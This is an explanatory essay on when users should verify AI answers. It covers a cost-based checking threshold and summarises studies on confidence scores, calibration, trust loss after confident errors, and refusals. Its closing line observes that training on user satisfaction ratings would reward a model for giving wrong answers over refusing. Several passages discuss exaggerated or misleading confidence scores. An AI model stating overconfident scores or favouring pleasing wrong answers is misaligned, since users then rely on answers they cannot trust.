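A user who can check an answer has to decide whether it is worth the effort. Let $p$ be the chance that the answer is right, $c$ the cost of checking it and $L$ the loss from acting on a wrong answer. If a check always reveals and corrects an error, checking costs $c$, while not checking costs $(1-p)L$ on average. The user should therefore check when

$$p < 1 - \frac{c}{L}$$

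If a check takes 5 minutes and fixing a mistake takes 50 minutes, the user should check any answer that is less than 90% likely to be right. That threshold would fall to 50% if fixing a mistake took only 10 minutes, and rise to 99% if it took 500.

If a model gives 100 answers, of which 60 have a 95% chance of being right and 40 have a 70% chance, then on average 85 will be right. The table shows the expected time spent under three policies when a mistake takes 50 minutes to fix.

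| Policy | Time spent checking | Errors left | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 0 minutes | 15 | 750 minutes |
| Check everything | 500 minutes | 0 | 500 minutes |
| Check answers with a score of 70% | 200 minutes | 3 | 350 minutes |

A model that reported 85% for every answer would be perfectly calibrated, but the user would still have to check every answer. Scores that distinguish the two groups save another 150 minutes, which is the practical value of discrimination. To benefit, the user needs a reliable way to check answers but no knowledge of the subject.

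Calibration matters too, because the user compares the score with a threshold. Suppose the same model reported 99% for the better group and 93% for the worse one. The AUC would not change, but both scores would be above the 90% threshold. A user who believed them would check nothing and lose 750 minutes. Someone who had checked enough earlier answers could learn that only 70% of the answers scored 93% are correct, but a new user could not.

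Most checks miss some errors. A check that catches a share $d$ of errors is worth making when $p < 1 - c/(dL)$. If a search catches half of them, the threshold falls from 90% to 80%. The user is then right to check fewer answers, although more errors will remain.

The same reasoning applies to leaving the question unanswered or passing it to someone else, if $c$ stands for the loss from doing so. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a system that detects cancer. A doctor loses much less by examining the scan by hand than a patient would lose from a wrong diagnosis, so even a fairly confident result may be worth checking.

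### Whether scores prompt people to check

Real users may not use scores in this way. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, each with an answer from GPT-4o mini that was right half the time. Participants could open the links in the answer or search the web. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw it in one of three forms:

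- **Whole answer:** a bar showing a single score that the model had stated.
- **Reasoning steps:** a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a score for each.
- **Words:** red shading that was darker where the model had given a word a lower probability.

None of the three ways of showing uncertainty made people more accurate. They were right 65.7% of the time with no uncertainty information, 61.7% with a single score, 64.6% with scored steps and 64.8% with shaded words, and these differences could be due to chance. Shaded words made people agree with the model more often (73.0% compared with 67.4%), and scored steps made them check less (0.32 link clicks per question compared with 0.56).

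The diagram of reasoning steps might have made checking seem unnecessary. One participant who saw it did not check because the tool seemed "to summarize all key information". This group still accepted about half of the wrong answers, so many of its members stopped checking too soon. Checking less could have saved time without harm if the scores had been accurate.

Showing people a single score did not clearly help them tell right answers from wrong ones either. They accepted 83% of right answers and 52% of wrong ones without the score, compared with 77% and 55% with it. The change is in the wrong direction but is not statistically reliable. The score did make people slightly less sure of their own final answers.

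These results come from an older model's scores and don't show whether better scores would help users. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately did not select questions on which the scores were accurate, and they suggest that overconfident scores may explain the lack of benefit. The percentages a model states are often nearly the same from one answer to the next, in which case they can't help users tell which answers are more reliable, however they are displayed.

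### Scores that mislead

A more controlled experiment shows that the effect of a confidence score depends heavily on whether it matches the answer's correctness. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles with five options each. After answering each one, participants saw advice from a scripted AI that was right half the time and expressed high, medium or low confidence. They could then change their answer.

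On eight puzzles, the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and the advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points. On seven others, it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence, and accuracy rose by only 2 points. When the AI gave the right answer with low confidence, participants who had started with a wrong answer kept a wrong answer more often than they corrected it.

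The size of the difference is uncertain. Advice mostly raises accuracy on puzzles where it is right, so the result depends partly on how many of those each set contained. Everyone also saw the same advice on the same puzzles, so some puzzles may have been easier to correct. The first set of scores, which Fregosi and colleagues call calibrated, was better than a real model's calibrated scores would be, because those would include some confident errors.

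#### Trust after confident errors

A misleading confidence score can affect how users judge later answers. Dhuliawala and colleagues ran a betting game with 60 questions about invented facts, so participants could not know or look up the answers. For each question, a simulated system gave an answer and a confidence percentage. Participants decided whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their decision and then learned the outcome.

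One group saw informative confidence percentages throughout. Another saw them for ten questions, then saw five wrong answers with confidence between 70% and 100%, and then saw informative percentages for 45 more questions. A third group saw the same sequence as the second, but with five right answers at low confidence in place of the five wrong ones.

The confident errors lowered the average bet from 7 cents to 5 and reduced how often people judged the answers correctly from 89% to 78%. After the first 15 questions, people who had seen no misleading confidence scores earned 5.2 cents per question, compared with 4.0 cents for those who had seen confident errors and 4.2 cents for those who had seen right answers with low confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) treats overconfidence and underconfidence alike, so it doesn't reflect the greater harm that confident errors do to trust.

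A second experiment varied the number of confident errors. After one error, the drop in bets could have been due to chance. After five, people bet an average of 5.3 cents in the last 20 questions, compared with 6.8 cents in the group that saw none. Their trust had not recovered, even though they were again judging almost as many answers correctly as that group (90% compared with 92%).

Participants' caution was reasonable at first. Under the simulation's settings, a participant would have seen on average 2.6 right answers with confidence between 70% and 85% in the first ten questions, followed by 2.5 wrong answers in the same range, so answers in that range had been right only about half the time. By the end of the game, those answers had been right about 85% of the time, so the continued low bets look more like overreaction.

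The game probably made the errors more striking than they would be in ordinary chatbot use. Apart from the deliberate errors, the percentages separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.96 (calculated from the same settings), far above the values for real models in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments. Participants also learned immediately whether each answer was right. A user who doesn't discover a confident error has no reason to lose trust and may act on the wrong answer.

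Distrust also spread from one subject to another. When the confident errors were all in mathematics or all in trivia, people's bets fell by 0.94 cents on that subject and by 0.53 cents on the other. This resembles the carryover between tasks that Biswas and colleagues measured. It could lead users to ignore a model's good scores on one subject because of bad ones on another.

#### Corrections and exaggerations

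A developer could warn users that a model's confidence scores are unreliable. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) found that these warnings helped people recognise bad scores and made them less likely to rely on the AI wrongly. But the warnings also made people distrust the AI and neglect useful advice. Correcting the scores would avoid this problem, if the developer has enough checked answers to do it.

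Some research suggests that exaggerated confidence scores can be better than accurate ones. Stanford HAI's *Worse AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* describes experiments in which groups of 50 people performed four tasks with an AI's advice. The proposed explanation is that people may ignore an accurate but unremarkable score but notice a more extreme one.

This could work for people who give advice too little weight, but it would mislead someone who uses a threshold, as when the model in the worked example reports 93% instead of 70%. Dhuliawala and colleagues also note that the research did not examine how miscalibration affects people over time. In their game, confident errors had lasting harmful effects.

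### Constant warnings and refusals

Most chatbots warn users that they can make mistakes, but Villavicencio and colleagues observe that people still often accept wrong answers without much scrutiny. A warning that accompanies every answer can't show users which ones to check, but it could encourage a habit of checking. Many participants in their study, including those who saw no uncertainty information, said they checked answers because they knew that AI makes mistakes.

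A confidence score that hardly changes, like Gemma 3 4B's, is in effect a constant warning or reassurance. People may also stop noticing a message they see every day. The experiments with medical questions typically lasted 20 to 24 minutes and the betting game about seven, so they can't show how attention changes over months.

A model can express doubt more selectively by declining to answer some questions. This might also make its other answers more credible, as it does when a friend admits to not knowing something. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 599 people and material from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each person rated 18 responses, including right answers, deliberately wrong ones and, in most groups, a few or many refusals.

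People did not think a system's answers were more accurate if it sometimes refused to answer. They may have had little reason to, because refusals make the remaining answers more reliable only if the system refuses questions it would probably have got wrong. In this experiment, the systems that refused some questions still gave wrong answers to others.

Nahar and colleagues found that participants were most satisfied with right answers, less satisfied with wrong ones and least satisfied with refusals, even though they rated wrong answers as less accurate than right ones. Giving a reason for the refusal, such as conflicting information, increased satisfaction when refusals were rare but not when they were frequent. People with a stronger desire for definite answers gave lower ratings to systems that refused to answer and were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

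Training a model on such satisfaction ratings would reward it for giving a wrong answer instead of refusing, even when the raters suspected the answer was wrong.
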